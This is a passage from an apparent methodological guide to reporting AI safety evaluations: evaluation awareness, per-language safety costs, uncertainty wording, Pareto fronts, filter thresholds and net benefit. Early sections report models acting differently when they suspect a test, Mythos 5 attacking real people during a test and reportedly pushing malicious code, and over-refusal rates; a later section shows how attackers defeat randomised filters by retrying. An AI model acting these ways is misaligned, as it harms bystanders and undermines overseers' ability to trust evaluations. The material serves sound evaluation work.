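Half of the improvement disappears when the prompt leaves out the extra line. The remaining 23 points may still overstate the improvement, since Fable 5.2 could have suspected a test without being told. The result comes from one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative, but the design is inexpensive and any laboratory could copy it.

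Laboratories are more likely to report how often a model suspects it is being tested than how that suspicion changes its behavior. cheema (2026) makes this complaint about Mythos 5.2's system card in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. According to the card, internal signals linked awareness of a test to a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. The card gives little information about whether awareness made those choices better or worse, so readers can't use the 43% to correct any of the safety figures.

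XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found newer models less aggressive than Mythos 5, but disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the difference. A report that can't separate these explanations should give the measured gain and say that part of it may not carry over to real use. AISI did roughly this when two earlier Claude models made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research, calling the result encouraging but adding that it couldn't rule out an effect of test awareness.

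Harmful behaviour should count as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation, as *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends. During an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

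### Who bears the cost

A safeguard can make a model much less helpful to some users even when the average loss is small. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) examined this across languages by comparing four open models with copies whose weights had been altered to remove the tendency to refuse. Each model and its altered copy answered 300 harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in each of six languages, including English. GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful, seeing each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders.

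Their "safety cost" is the percentage of comparisons that the altered copy wins, so it isn't the same as the safety tax. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower it was than in English.

| Language | Gemma-3 | Qwen2.5 | Llama-3.3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | +16.1 | +5.6 | −6.0 | −1.8 |
| Vietnamese | +20.1 | +11.6 | +1.8 | −10.4 |
| Arabic | +19.3 | +12.9 | +4.6 | −13.3 |
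| Korean | +20.1 | +12.2 | +3.8 | −13.6 |
| Thai | +21.1 | +12.5 | −1.2 | −12.4 |
| Average | +19.3 | +10.9 | +0.6 | −10.3 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the cost is "consistently" higher for people who don't use English. That holds for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, but with Qwen3 the cost is highest in English. With 300 prompts per language, differences of up to about 8 points could be due to chance, and every difference in the Llama-3.3 column falls within that range. The average over all four models is about 5 points, which doesn't accurately describe any one of them.

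Yoon and colleagues attribute Qwen3's result to its safeguards failing to engage outside English, but their own figures fit this explanation poorly. On a set of jailbreak prompts, Qwen3 gave unsafe answers 6.7% of the time in both English and Thai, and less often in Chinese.

"Cost" is also a slightly misleading name, because the original Gemma-3, with its safeguards, was more helpful overall than the altered copy. The copy won only 17.5% of comparisons in English and about 37% in the other languages, so the original's advantage was much smaller outside English. Part of that advantage may exist because the alteration damaged the copy, which also scored slightly lower on general ability tests.

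The gap for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 seems real, though. When Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, it shrank by about 30% but remained, and a second AI judge found nearly the same gaps. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese picked the same winner as the judge in 88% to 93% of cases where neither called a tie. On ordinary prompts that shouldn't trigger any safeguard, the gap fell to 6.2 points for Gemma-3 and disappeared for Qwen2.5.

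On two of the three prompt sets, refusals explained little of this difference. The models answered, but their answers were less usable or less complete. A table of over-refusal rates by language would therefore miss much of the difference, so it also needs a row for answer quality.

Unnecessary refusals and harmful compliance also harm different groups to different degrees, which overall averages hide. In the 21-model audit, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of ToxiGen's harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Airavata-7B's rate of harmful compliance was 4.2% overall but 9.0% for prompts about mental disability.

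Breaking results down by group makes each sample smaller. A developer that splits 1,000 harmful requests evenly across ten languages has only 100 for each, so even if the model complies with none of the requests in one language, its true compliance rate there could be as high as 3%. When there are many groups, the worst one will also look bad partly by chance. It is better to choose the groups in advance, report the number of requests in each and retest the worst group with new prompts.

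### Wording the uncertainty column

Drug assessors have had the same difficulty stating uncertainty. Zafiropoulos and colleagues analysed the 263 uncertainties in European assessments of cancer drugs and found that some entries described a flaw in the evidence, others its consequence, and others only what should happen next. Readers can't tell from an entry such as "overall survival is uncertain" why it is uncertain, how serious the uncertainty is, or what is being done about it.

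They propose four elements for each entry: the cause of the uncertainty, the aspect of the drug it affects, the type of doubt and the strategy for dealing with it. The type of doubt was too little information in 75% of cases, unreliable information in 19%, and conflicting or hard-to-interpret results in the rest. Choices about how to develop and test the drug caused 65% of the uncertainties, so better planning could, in theory, have prevented them. The same is probably true of many gaps in AI reports, such as testing only in English.

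The scheme is a starting point. Only two experienced assessors gave feedback on it, both of them co-authors of the study, and the study didn't test whether different people would classify the same uncertainty in the same way. It also has no element for how much an uncertainty matters, which a reader weighing a trade-off needs most. Adding a limit on the true value gives a form of words that fits in a table cell:

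*Because [cause], [measure] for [use or group] is [imprecise, unreliable, conflicting or hard to interpret] and could be as bad as [value]. The developer [action].*

Here are some invented entries:

| Result | Entry in the uncertainty column |
|---|---|
| Harmful compliance: 0 of 100 | Because the test had only 100 requests, the rate is imprecise and could be as high as 3%. The developer will test 10,000 before wider release. |
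| Harmful compliance: 0.1% | Because two judges disagree about answers with disclaimers, the rate is unreliable and could be 1.1% or more. Two people will label 300 disputed answers. |
| Harmful actions by the agent: down 5 points | Because the model suspected a test in most runs, the gain in real use is hard to interpret and could be zero. The developer will repeat the test with and without cues that it is a test. |
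| Over-refusal: 4% | Because all prompts were in English, the rate for other languages is unknown. The developer accepts this for an English-only release. |

The last entry gives no limit because the developer has no data to calculate one from. Writing "unknown" is more useful than leaving the cell blank, because a reader could take a blank cell to mean there is no uncertainty.

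## Plotting the Pareto front

An effects table works well for three or four configurations, but with twenty it is hard to see which are worth considering. A plot makes this easier. Each configuration is a point, with one measure on each axis, and the undominated configurations lie along one edge of the cloud of points.

### Finding the front

Súkeník and Lampert (2022), in *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning*, define dominance for measures where lower is better. Option *x* dominates option *y* if:

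*xᵢ ≤ yᵢ for every measure i, and xⱼ < yⱼ for at least one measure j*

If higher is better, as with tasks solved, an evaluator can use the opposite measure, tasks failed. With two measures, finding the front takes one pass through a sorted list:

1. Sort the options by the first measure, lowest first, and settle ties by the second.
2. Keep the first option.
3. Go down the list, and keep an option only if it is lower on the second measure than every option kept so far.

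Options with identical figures on both measures stay or go together. With three or more measures, the simplest method is to compare every pair.

This table lists five models from the 21-model audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, sorted by over-refusal on OR-Bench. The fourth column converts each rate into a number of responses.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | Harmful prompts answered, of 655 | Dominated by |
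|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | about 195 | none |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | about 1 | none |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% | 0 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | about 2 | Qwen, Falcon |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | about 77 | Qwen, Falcon, Llama |

DeepSeek stays on the Pareto front because it is the most capable model. Qwen has a lower harmful compliance rate than DeepSeek, and Falcon has a lower rate than Qwen, so both stay too. Llama and Airavata are not on the front because each does worse than Qwen on both measures.

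Al Hasan and Biswas describe the front as the models for which no other model has both lower over-refusal and lower harmful compliance. Under that wording, a model with zero harmful compliance is always on the front, however much it refuses. Llama-2-7B would be on it with 10.38% over-refusal, even though Qwen-2.5-32B also answered no harmful prompts and refused only 0.17% of harmless ones. Under the stricter definition above, Qwen-2.5-32B dominates Llama-2-7B.

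Some writers call an option "Pareto-dominant" when it is only on the front. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, uses the term for DeepSeek V3, which scored 0.87 on the longest tasks at a moderate price. MiniMax M2.5 scored 0.89 at a higher price, so neither dominates the other.

### A place that rests on one response

OR-Bench has 80,359 harmless prompts but only 655 harmful ones, so Qwen's 0.16% is about one response. Falcon answered no harmful prompts, but it refused about 7,000 more harmless ones than Qwen. If Falcon had answered one harmful prompt, or Qwen one fewer, Qwen would dominate Falcon, and Falcon would not be on the front.

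Evaluators can check how fragile a model's place on the front is by resampling. They draw 655 harmful prompts at random from the original 655, allowing repeats, find the front again, and do this many times. About 37% of these samples will leave out the one prompt that Qwen answered, and in those samples Falcon drops off the front. Resampling still understates how fragile Falcon's place is. Falcon answered none of the original prompts, so it will answer none in any sample, although its true rate could be as high as 0.46%.

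Falcon has no advantage over Qwen on the audit's other tests. The two models had the same harmful compliance rate on XSTest (zero) and on ToxiGen (0.01%), and Qwen refused less than half as many harmless prompts as Falcon on both. A fair report would list Falcon as probably dominated.

DeepSeek's place among the five models on the front is much more secure. It refused 0.54 percentage points fewer harmless prompts than Qwen, a far larger difference than chance would produce across 80,000 prompts. But it also answered about 195 times as many harmful prompts, which shows that a model can be on the front even when it is hard to think of anyone who should choose it.

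### What the front leaves out

All three of these models drop off the front when the plot includes all 22 models in the audit's results, counting the two that acted as judges. Only Mistral-7B (0.04%, 13.79%) and Qwen-2.5-32B (0.17%, 0.00%) are undominated. The earlier front was correct only for the five models it compared. A developer that picks its own rivals can nearly always find a set that puts its product on the front, so evaluators have to explain how they chose the models.

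A plot can also miss the best option because nobody has tried it yet. *ParetoSaddler* (2026) describes an automated search for better agent set-ups on GAIA2, a benchmark of agent tasks. The default set-up scored 56.22% at $0.78 per task. The search found set-ups that scored 61% to 63% at $0.44 to $0.47 per task, so they dominate the default on both quality and cost.

When a developer tries many options, though, some will look good by luck. Suppose a developer writes ten system prompts, each with a true harmful compliance rate of 5%, and tests each on a separate set of 100 harmful requests. There is a 72% chance that at least one prompt will score 2% or lower, and that prompt may well appear on the front.

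Súkeník and Lampert prove more generally that, given enough data, every option on the true front has a counterpart on the measured front that is nearly as good on every measure. But an option on the measured front can be far from every option on the true front. Their example is a set of classifiers that predict coin flips. The more complex classifiers fit the recorded flips better, so classifiers of every level of complexity appear on the measured front for complexity and error. On new flips, every classifier is right half the time, so only the simplest are on the true front.

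The remedy is to retest the options on the front with new data. The GAIA2 figures meet this requirement because they come from tasks that were not used in the search.

A Pareto front also doesn't determine which of its models to use. Moving from Mistral-7B to Qwen-2.5-32B adds 0.13 points of over-refusal and removes 13.79 points of harmful compliance. Nearly everyone would accept that trade-off, but the choice still depends on how they weigh the two errors.

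### Adding a third measure

Any measure without an axis has no effect on the front. Qwen-2.5-32B is more than four times the size of Mistral-7B, and a deployer with modest hardware may be unable to run it. With model size as a third measure, where smaller is better, five models are undominated: Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Falcon-3-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-32B. The three additions return because the model that dominated them is larger. (Falcon and Gemma still owe their places to that one response by the smaller Qwen.)

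An extra measure can add options to the front but can't remove any, except by breaking an exact tie. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, calculate how quickly this makes dominance useless. If *m* measures are unrelated and there are no ties, the chance that one of two random options dominates the other is:

*1 ÷ 2^(m − 1)*

When measures are independent, the chance that one of two options beats the other on every measure is 50% with two measures, 25% with three and 0.2% with ten. The chance is lower when the measures conflict, as they do in a trade-off. In simulated problems, fewer than 5% of options were undominated with two measures, about half with seven, and more than 99% with twenty.

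If an effects table has nine rows, almost every option will be on the Pareto front. A developer could add measures until its model came first on one of them, then truthfully announce that the model is "on the Pareto front". It is better to choose two or three measures for the plot before seeing the results and leave the rest in the table.

### Joining the points

Pareto fronts are most familiar in AI evaluation from plots of agents' accuracy against their cost. The practice goes back to Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, who ran agents five times each on the 164 programming problems of the HumanEval benchmark. These are some of their results:

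| Agent | Accuracy | Total cost | Undominated | On the convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 73.9% | $0.05 | yes | yes |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 | yes | yes |
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% | $1.93 | yes | no |
| LDB with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 91.0% | $2.19 | yes | no |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 | yes | yes |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 | yes | yes |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 | no | no |

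LDB and LATS, both from earlier papers, are elaborate agents that debug their programs or search through alternatives. The other four are simple baselines. Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one whenever the program fails the example tests. Warming asks GPT-4 again, up to five times, with increasing randomness. LATS solved fewer problems than warming and cost about 55 times as much, but a ranking by accuracy alone would not show the difference in cost.

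The last column follows Kapoor and colleagues, who join points with straight lines and keep only the outermost lines, which form part of a shape called the *convex hull*. The lines represent mixtures of two agents, since a user can choose between them at random for each problem. If 76% of problems go to warming and the rest to escalation, the expected cost is $1.93 and the expected accuracy is 91.2%. GPT-4 alone costs the same but scores 89.6%, so this mixture dominates it even though no single agent does.

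The idea is older than AI agents. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* uses the hull to discard classifiers that can't be the best choice under any misclassification costs. *A graphical analysis of cost-sensitive regression problems* (2012) adds that a mixture reaches points on the line only "in expectation". This hardly matters for cost and accuracy, because both will settle near their expected values over thousands of problems.

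*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine models and nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs. It also included the option of using no agent, which has zero accuracy and costs nothing. The most expensive model tested was on the front for only one of the nine benchmarks. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the front for a given benchmark.

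The choice of cost measure changed which models were on the front. Claude Opus 4.1 was on it for one of eight benchmarks with cost measured in dollars, but for three with cost measured in tokens. A plot that uses prices also needs a date, because price changes can make the front out of date without any change to the models. OpenAI, for example, cut the price of its model o3 by 80% after release.

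A plot of accuracy against cost also leaves out harm. Kapoor and colleagues note that benchmarks for web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details while trying to answer. Both agents could therefore appear at the same point on the plot.

The models on Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard are now old, and the team has paused adding new ones, according to the project's website. Some results were also plotted in the wrong place. On a customer-service benchmark, an all-purpose agent set-up appeared to trail another by 13 points, but *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) traced the gap to an error in the grading software. The maintainers reproduced the error and added a disclosure within five weeks. They could do so because they had kept a record of every run, which is a good reason for laboratories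 to keep theirs.

### Why a mixture makes a poor safeguard

The same straight lines can be used on a plot of over-refusal and harmful compliance if each person asks only once. Suppose a strict filter has 10% over-refusal and 1% harmful compliance, and a lax one has 2% and 20%. A developer that sends a random 30% of requests to the lax filter and the rest to the strict one can expect 7.6% over-refusal and 6.7% harmful compliance, which is a point on the line between the two filters.

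An attacker can ask again. Take a harmful request that the lax filter lets through and the strict one blocks. If the system chooses a filter afresh for each attempt, the chance of reaching the lax one within *k* attempts is:

*1 − 0.7^k*

| Attempts | Chance of reaching the lax filter |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 97% |
| 20 | 99.9% |

The mixture is barely better than the lax filter alone against someone willing to try ten times, yet harmless users still face the strict filter 70% of the time. They can also try again, but a student with a chemistry question is more likely to give up than an attacker.

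Permanently assigning each account to one filter would stop simple retries. But 30% of attackers would then always get the lax filter, and the others could open more accounts. The same formula would apply, with *k* as the number of accounts.

Averages work for cost because costs add up and the person paying cares about the total. They work less well for misuse, because someone who wants a working exploit needs only one answer. The hull is still reasonable for unintended harms that accumulate, such as an agent occasionally deleting the wrong file.

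For misuse, the hull can even lead a developer to discard the better option. Imagine a third filter with 6% over-refusal and 11% harmful compliance. Neither of the other two dominates it, but an equal mixture of them would average 6% and 10.5%, so the third filter falls inside the hull. Yet it gives the same verdict every time someone repeats a request, whereas the mixture lets a request that only the strict filter blocks through within ten attempts 99.9% of the time. (Attackers can still reword a request, against either system.)

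Plots of misuse should therefore connect the points on the front with steps. From each point, the line runs horizontally until it is directly above the next point, then drops vertically to it. For every position on the line, at least one tested option does as well or better, without any mixing of options.

### Summarising a front by its area

To compare two whole fronts, such as those of two adjustable filters, people often reduce each to its *hypervolume*. With two measures, this is the area of the region that the front dominates, up to a chosen *reference point* that is worse than every option. A larger area is better. Allmendinger and colleagues note that hypervolume is consistent with dominance, so a front can't have the larger area if the other front dominates it.

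When neither front dominates the other, the winner can depend on the reference point. Suppose filter P has one setting, with 4% over-refusal and 4% harmful compliance. Filter Q has two, one with rates of 1% and 9% and the other with 9% and 1%. If the reference point is 10% on both measures, P covers a square of 6 × 6 = 36. Q covers two rectangles of 9 × 1 that overlap in a square of 1 × 1, so its area is 9 + 9 − 1 = 17. Other reference points give different results:

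| Reference point (both measures) | Area for P | Area for Q |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8% | 33.6 | 13.4 |
| 10% | 36 | 17 |
| 17% | 169 | 192 |
| 20% | 256 | 297 |

P wins with the near reference points and Q with the distant ones, because a distant point gives more credit for extreme settings. There is no single accepted convention for placing the reference point. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) sets it a tenth of the front's range beyond the front's worst values, which is 9.8% here, so P wins. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) suggests going a full range beyond them if the user prefers extreme options, which is 17% here, so Q wins.

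Hypervolume also undervalues improvements in rare harms. In an example adapted from *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (Watanabe, 2023), a filter has 5% over-refusal and 0.1% harmful compliance, and the reference point is 10% on both. The hypervolume is the area (10 − 5) × (10 − 0.1) = 49.5. Cutting harmful compliance tenfold, to 0.01%, raises the area by 0.9%, while cutting over-refusal from 5% to 4.9% raises it by 2%. Tuning a filter to maximise hypervolume would therefore mostly mean reducing over-refusal.

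Hypervolume is useful to researchers who have to compare hundreds of fronts from competing search methods. It is mostly unnecessary in a report on one AI system, and a report that includes it should also show the reference point and the front.

### Drawing the plot

A plot should include every option the developer tested, with the dominated ones in a paler colour. Readers can then see how many options the developer tried and how far the dominated ones are from the front.

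Each point needs error bars on both measures. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) give a 95% interval for each agent's accuracy and cost, along with the highest and lowest values from its five runs. These ranges show that the 0.1-point advantage of LDB with GPT-4 over warming is too small to distinguish from variation between runs. If evaluators repeat the whole comparison many times, they can also draw a band around the front. Watanabe's software finds the stepped lines that a quarter, half and three quarters of the runs reached, and shades the area between the quarter and three-quarter lines.

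The axes should show the full range. Kapoor and colleagues' main plot starts at 70% accuracy, so a gap of 3 points takes up a tenth of the height. They warn readers about this and give the full version in an appendix, but starting the main plot at zero would make the warning unnecessary. On a full axis for the five audited models, Qwen, Falcon and Llama would be almost level on harmful compliance, which is about right because they differ by one or two responses.

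If the harm is rare and serious, the difference between a rate of 0.1% and 0.01% may matter a great deal but be invisible on an axis that runs from 0% to 100%. A second panel with a logarithmic scale makes the difference visible. A logarithmic scale cannot show zero, so a model with no observed harm should appear at the upper limit of its confidence interval.

Finally, the developer should mark the baseline and the configuration it released. In the earlier invented example of a new model and its filter, a plot of tasks failed against harmful compliance has the filtered model and the version with the longer system prompt very close together on the front. The previous release is not on the front. On a second plot, of over-refusal against harmful compliance, all four options are on the front, but the released one has much more over-refusal than the rest.

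## Choosing and disclosing the operating point

A developer that picks a system with an adjustable filter also has to decide how strict to make the filter. Its report has to show how much capability or safety it gives up at the chosen setting, and how much it would have given up at the settings it rejected.

### How a threshold produces a curve

A filter blocks every request that scores above its threshold, so an evaluator can score sets of harmful and harmless requests once, then try many thresholds on the stored scores. Each threshold gives a *detection rate*, the share of harmful requests blocked, and a *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless requests blocked. If the model answers everything that gets through, harmful compliance is 100% minus the detection rate, and over-refusal equals the false-alarm rate.

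Here are four settings of an invented filter:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 55% | 0.01% |
| 0.8 (setting B) | 80% | 0.05% |
| 0.5 (setting A) | 95% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 6% |

Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. The developer of this filter could truthfully announce that it detects 99% of harmful requests, but at that threshold it also blocks one harmless request in 17. A filter that blocked everything would detect 100%, so a detection rate means very little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Anthropic left out that false-alarm rate for Fable 5's new filter.

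Even a pair of rates can mislead when two filters' curves cross. Suppose a rival filter detects 90% of harmful requests at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and 85% at 0.05%. The filter in the table detects 5 percentage points more than the rival at the higher false-alarm rate and 5 points less at the lower one, so each developer could publish the comparison that favors its own filter.

Some reports summarise the whole curve by the area under it, which is the chance that a random harmful request gets a higher score than a random harmless one. This avoids choosing an operating point, but most of the area comes from false-alarm rates that no developer would accept. For this filter, almost all of it comes from settings that block more than 1% of harmless requests.

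### One harmful request in 10,000

Suppose the developer is choosing between settings A and B, and that one request in 10,000 is harmful. These are the invented results for a million requests, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Setting A | Setting B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 95 | 80 | 15 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 5,000 | about 500 | about 4,500 |

Compared with B, A stops 15 more harmful requests and blocks about 4,500 more harmless ones, or 300 for each. A is the right choice if stopping one more harmful request is worth blocking more than 300 harmless ones; otherwise B is. Blocking 300 harmless requests may seem acceptable to stop one that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it would be absurd to do so to stop a request for a rude poem.

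A developer could make A's trade-off look much better by reporting its overall average, which is only 53 harmless requests blocked for each harmful one stopped. That average includes the 80 harmful requests that B would also have stopped, while blocking about 6 harmless ones for each. The choice between A and B depends on the 15 additional harmful requests that only A stops.

This problem is hard to see in most tests because harmful requests make up a far larger share of them than of real traffic. On a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, A classifies 97.3% of requests correctly and B 90.0%, so A looks more accurate. On the real mix, A classifies 99.50% correctly and B 99.95%. But accuracy is a poor measure there too, since having no filter would be 99.99% accurate. Accuracy counts a missed harmful request and a blocked harmless one as equally bad, and hardly anyone believes they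 are.

The number of harmless requests blocked for each extra harmful one stopped is:

*(difference in false-alarm rates ÷ difference in detection rates) × (harmless requests ÷ harmful requests)*

For A and B this is (0.45 ÷ 15) × 9,999, or about 300. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the figure would be about 30, and if one in 100,000 were, it would be about 3,000. Two companies that deploy the same filter and weigh harm the same way could therefore need different settings.

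The share of harmful requests is hard to measure. If reviewers read 100,000 randomly chosen requests and find 10 harmful ones, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 5 to 18 per 100,000. The figure of 300 could then be anywhere from about 160 to 630, even if both the filter's rates were known exactly.

### Net benefit

Doctors face the same problem when they use a test or a prediction to decide whom to treat. *Decision curve analysis* gives the example of two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One had a larger area under its curve (0.67 against 0.61), but its predicted probabilities were somewhat inaccurate. A doctor can't tell from either fact which model would lead to better decisions.

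According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin introduced a method for answering that question in 2006. It calculates a *net benefit*, which counts the patients a test correctly identifies and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm. In the terms used for filters:

*net benefit = detection rate × share harmful − false-alarm rate × share harmless × w*

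The penalty *w* is the odds of disease at the *threshold probability*, the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would treat. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of a missed cancer that does four times as much harm as an unnecessary invasive procedure. A patient should then have the procedure only if the risk of cancer is above 1 ÷ (4 + 1), or 20%. The odds at 20% are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, so *w* is 0.25, and four unnecessary procedures cancel out one cancer found.

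For a filter, the exchange rate is the number of harmless requests worth blocking to stop one harmful request, and *w* is 1 divided by that rate. At an exchange rate of 300, a developer should block any request with more than a 1 in 301 chance of being harmful. The table gives the net benefit of the invented settings per million requests, measured as harmful requests stopped minus the penalty for false alarms.

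| Exchange rate | Setting A | Setting B | Block nothing | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −905 | −20 | 0 | −199,880 |
| 100 | 45 | 75 | 0 | −9,899 |
| 300 | 78 | 78 | 0 | −3,233 |
| 1,000 | 90 | 79.5 | 0 | −900 |

A and B tie at 300, as they should. The columns for blocking nothing and blocking everything are a useful check, and correspond to the medical defaults of treating nobody and treating everyone. At an exchange rate of 5, A and B are both worse than having no filter, which a reader would miss by comparing only A with B.

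No measurement can supply the exchange rate. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the ratio behind the threshold probability as typically subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients. A decision curve therefore plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, so that readers can look up their own. The range still needs a justification. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* used thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, which the researchers chose because they lie above the usual rate of bleeding after tonsil surgery, 0.8% to 3.5%, but below the level at which not intervening would be unreasonable. An AI developer could give a similar reason in two sentences.

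Doctors can use the threshold probability directly as the cut-off for treatment, provided the model's probabilities are accurate. A filter's score, however, often isn't a probability. Even when it is, a filter trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests will give scores that are far too high for real traffic. If one real request in 10,000 is harmful, a request that this filter scores at 50% has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. The developer therefore has to choose the exchange rate first and then find the score threshold with the highest net benefit for the real mix of requests.

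### What to publish about the setting

A developer should publish both rates at the chosen threshold, the same rates for the neighbouring thresholds it rejected, and the assumed share of harmful requests. For the invented filter, that takes one small table:

| Threshold | Harmful stopped per million | Harmless blocked per million | Extra harmless blocked for each extra harmful one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
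| 0.9 | 55 | 100 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 500 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 5,000 | 300 |
| 0.2 | 99 | 60,000 | 13,750 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it, and the first row with having no filter. If the developer chooses 0.8, it is acting as if stopping one harmful request were worth blocking between 16 and 300 harmless ones. If it chooses 0.5, the range is 300 to 13,750. Readers can work out this range even if the developer never considered an exchange rate, and can then judge whether it seems reasonable for the harm in question. A developer with separate filters for biology and hacking should be able to explain why the two ranges differ.

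An accompanying note might read: "We run the filter at a threshold of 0.8, which we chose using 20,000 harmless and 2,000 harmful requests from May and tested once on new requests from June. We rejected 0.5 because it would interrupt 4,500 more harmless requests per million to stop 15 more harmful ones, and because a second filter checks the answers."

Publishing such figures should give attackers little help, though developers may worry about it. Developers can keep the score threshold secret, since readers need only the rates. An attacker who reads that a filter misses a fifth of harmful requests learns that it is worth trying again, but would learn that within a few attempts anyway.

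### Ways to pick a flattering point

A developer can publish both rates and still choose the point in a way that flatters the system, often without meaning to.

Suppose a developer uses its test data to set the threshold. It wants at most 0.5% false alarms and has 1,000 harmless test prompts, so it lowers the threshold as far as it can while blocking only five of them, then reports a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. This isn't a fair test of the threshold, because the same prompts were used to set it. On new requests, the false-alarm rate will average 0.6%, and there is about a 62% chance that it will exceed the 0.5% limit.

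Developers can also pick the best of many checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. As with the ten invented system prompts, the winner's score is partly due to luck. If 20 checkpoints each detect 80% of harmful requests and their errors are unrelated, the best will score about 85% on average in a test of 200 such requests. Testing them all on the same prompts usually makes their errors more alike, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

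Comparing a tuned system with a rival's default setting can show an improvement that doesn't exist. The invented filter detects 15 points more at setting A than at setting B, so a developer could run it at A as the "new" filter and at B as the "rival" and report the difference as a gain. The same can happen between releases. If a company allows 0.05% false alarms in one release and 0.5% in the next, it can announce that detection rose from 80% to 95% when only the false-alarm limit has changed.

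| Practice | How it shows in a report | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold on the test data | The false-alarm rate lands exactly on the limit, and the report describes only one set of prompts | Setting the threshold on separate data and running the final test once |
| Showing the best of many checkpoints | The report doesn't give the number of versions tried or the rule for choosing one | Fixing the rule in advance and retesting the winner on new prompts |
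| Comparing a tuned system with a rival's default | The rival's setting is missing or "default", and the false-alarm rates differ | Tuning both on the same data, to the same false-alarm rate |
| Changing the limit between releases | The limit differs from the one in the previous report, or neither report gives one | Reporting the new system at the old limit as well |

None of these signs proves that anything is wrong. A company may have good reasons to loosen its limit, for instance because a new model can do more damage. It can still report the result at the old limit, and it doesn't need to rerun the evaluation if it has stored the scores.

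### Setting the threshold on separate data

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) shows how a developer can choose a threshold to meet a limit stated in advance. The method combines a "primary" model, which is cheap or especially helpful, with a "guardian" model, which is more accurate or more cautious. The primary model scores every possible answer to a question. If the top answer outscores every other by more than the threshold, the system uses it. Otherwise, the guardian chooses among the answers that scored close to the top.

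Suppose the primary model scores four answers at 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.3, no other answer scores close enough to the top answer, so the system uses the top answer. With a threshold of 0.4, the second answer also qualifies, and the guardian chooses between the two. Raising the threshold leaves more decisions to the guardian, which lowers the risk but gives up some of the savings or helpfulness.

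The user states a risk budget, such as a loss of at most 10% of answers that the guardian would have got right. The method then finds the lowest threshold that satisfies this rule on a separate set of *n* calibration questions:

*(losses + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ budget*

The added 1 works like an imaginary extra question that the system fails. With 400 calibration questions and a budget of 10%, the rule allows 39 losses instead of 40. This stricter limit keeps the expected loss on a new question within the budget, as long as new questions resemble the calibration ones.

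Overman and Bayati tested the method on 684 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, with GPT-4.1 nano as the primary model and the larger GPT-4.1 as the guardian. They set the threshold on 400 questions, measured the results on the other 284, and repeated this with 30 random splits. The last column compares the method's accuracy with that of choosing between the two models at random, at the same average cost.

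| Budget for lost accuracy | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions | Compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary model alone | 55.9% | $0.03 | |
| 25 points | 62.1% | $0.19 | −1.1 points |
| 20 points | 67.2% | $0.23 | +1.9 points |
| 15 points | 71.4% | $0.30 | +2.9 points |
| 10 points | 76.6% | $0.41 | +3.1 points |
| 5 points | 80.6% | $0.52 | +1.6 points |
| Guardian alone | 83.3% | $0.62 | |

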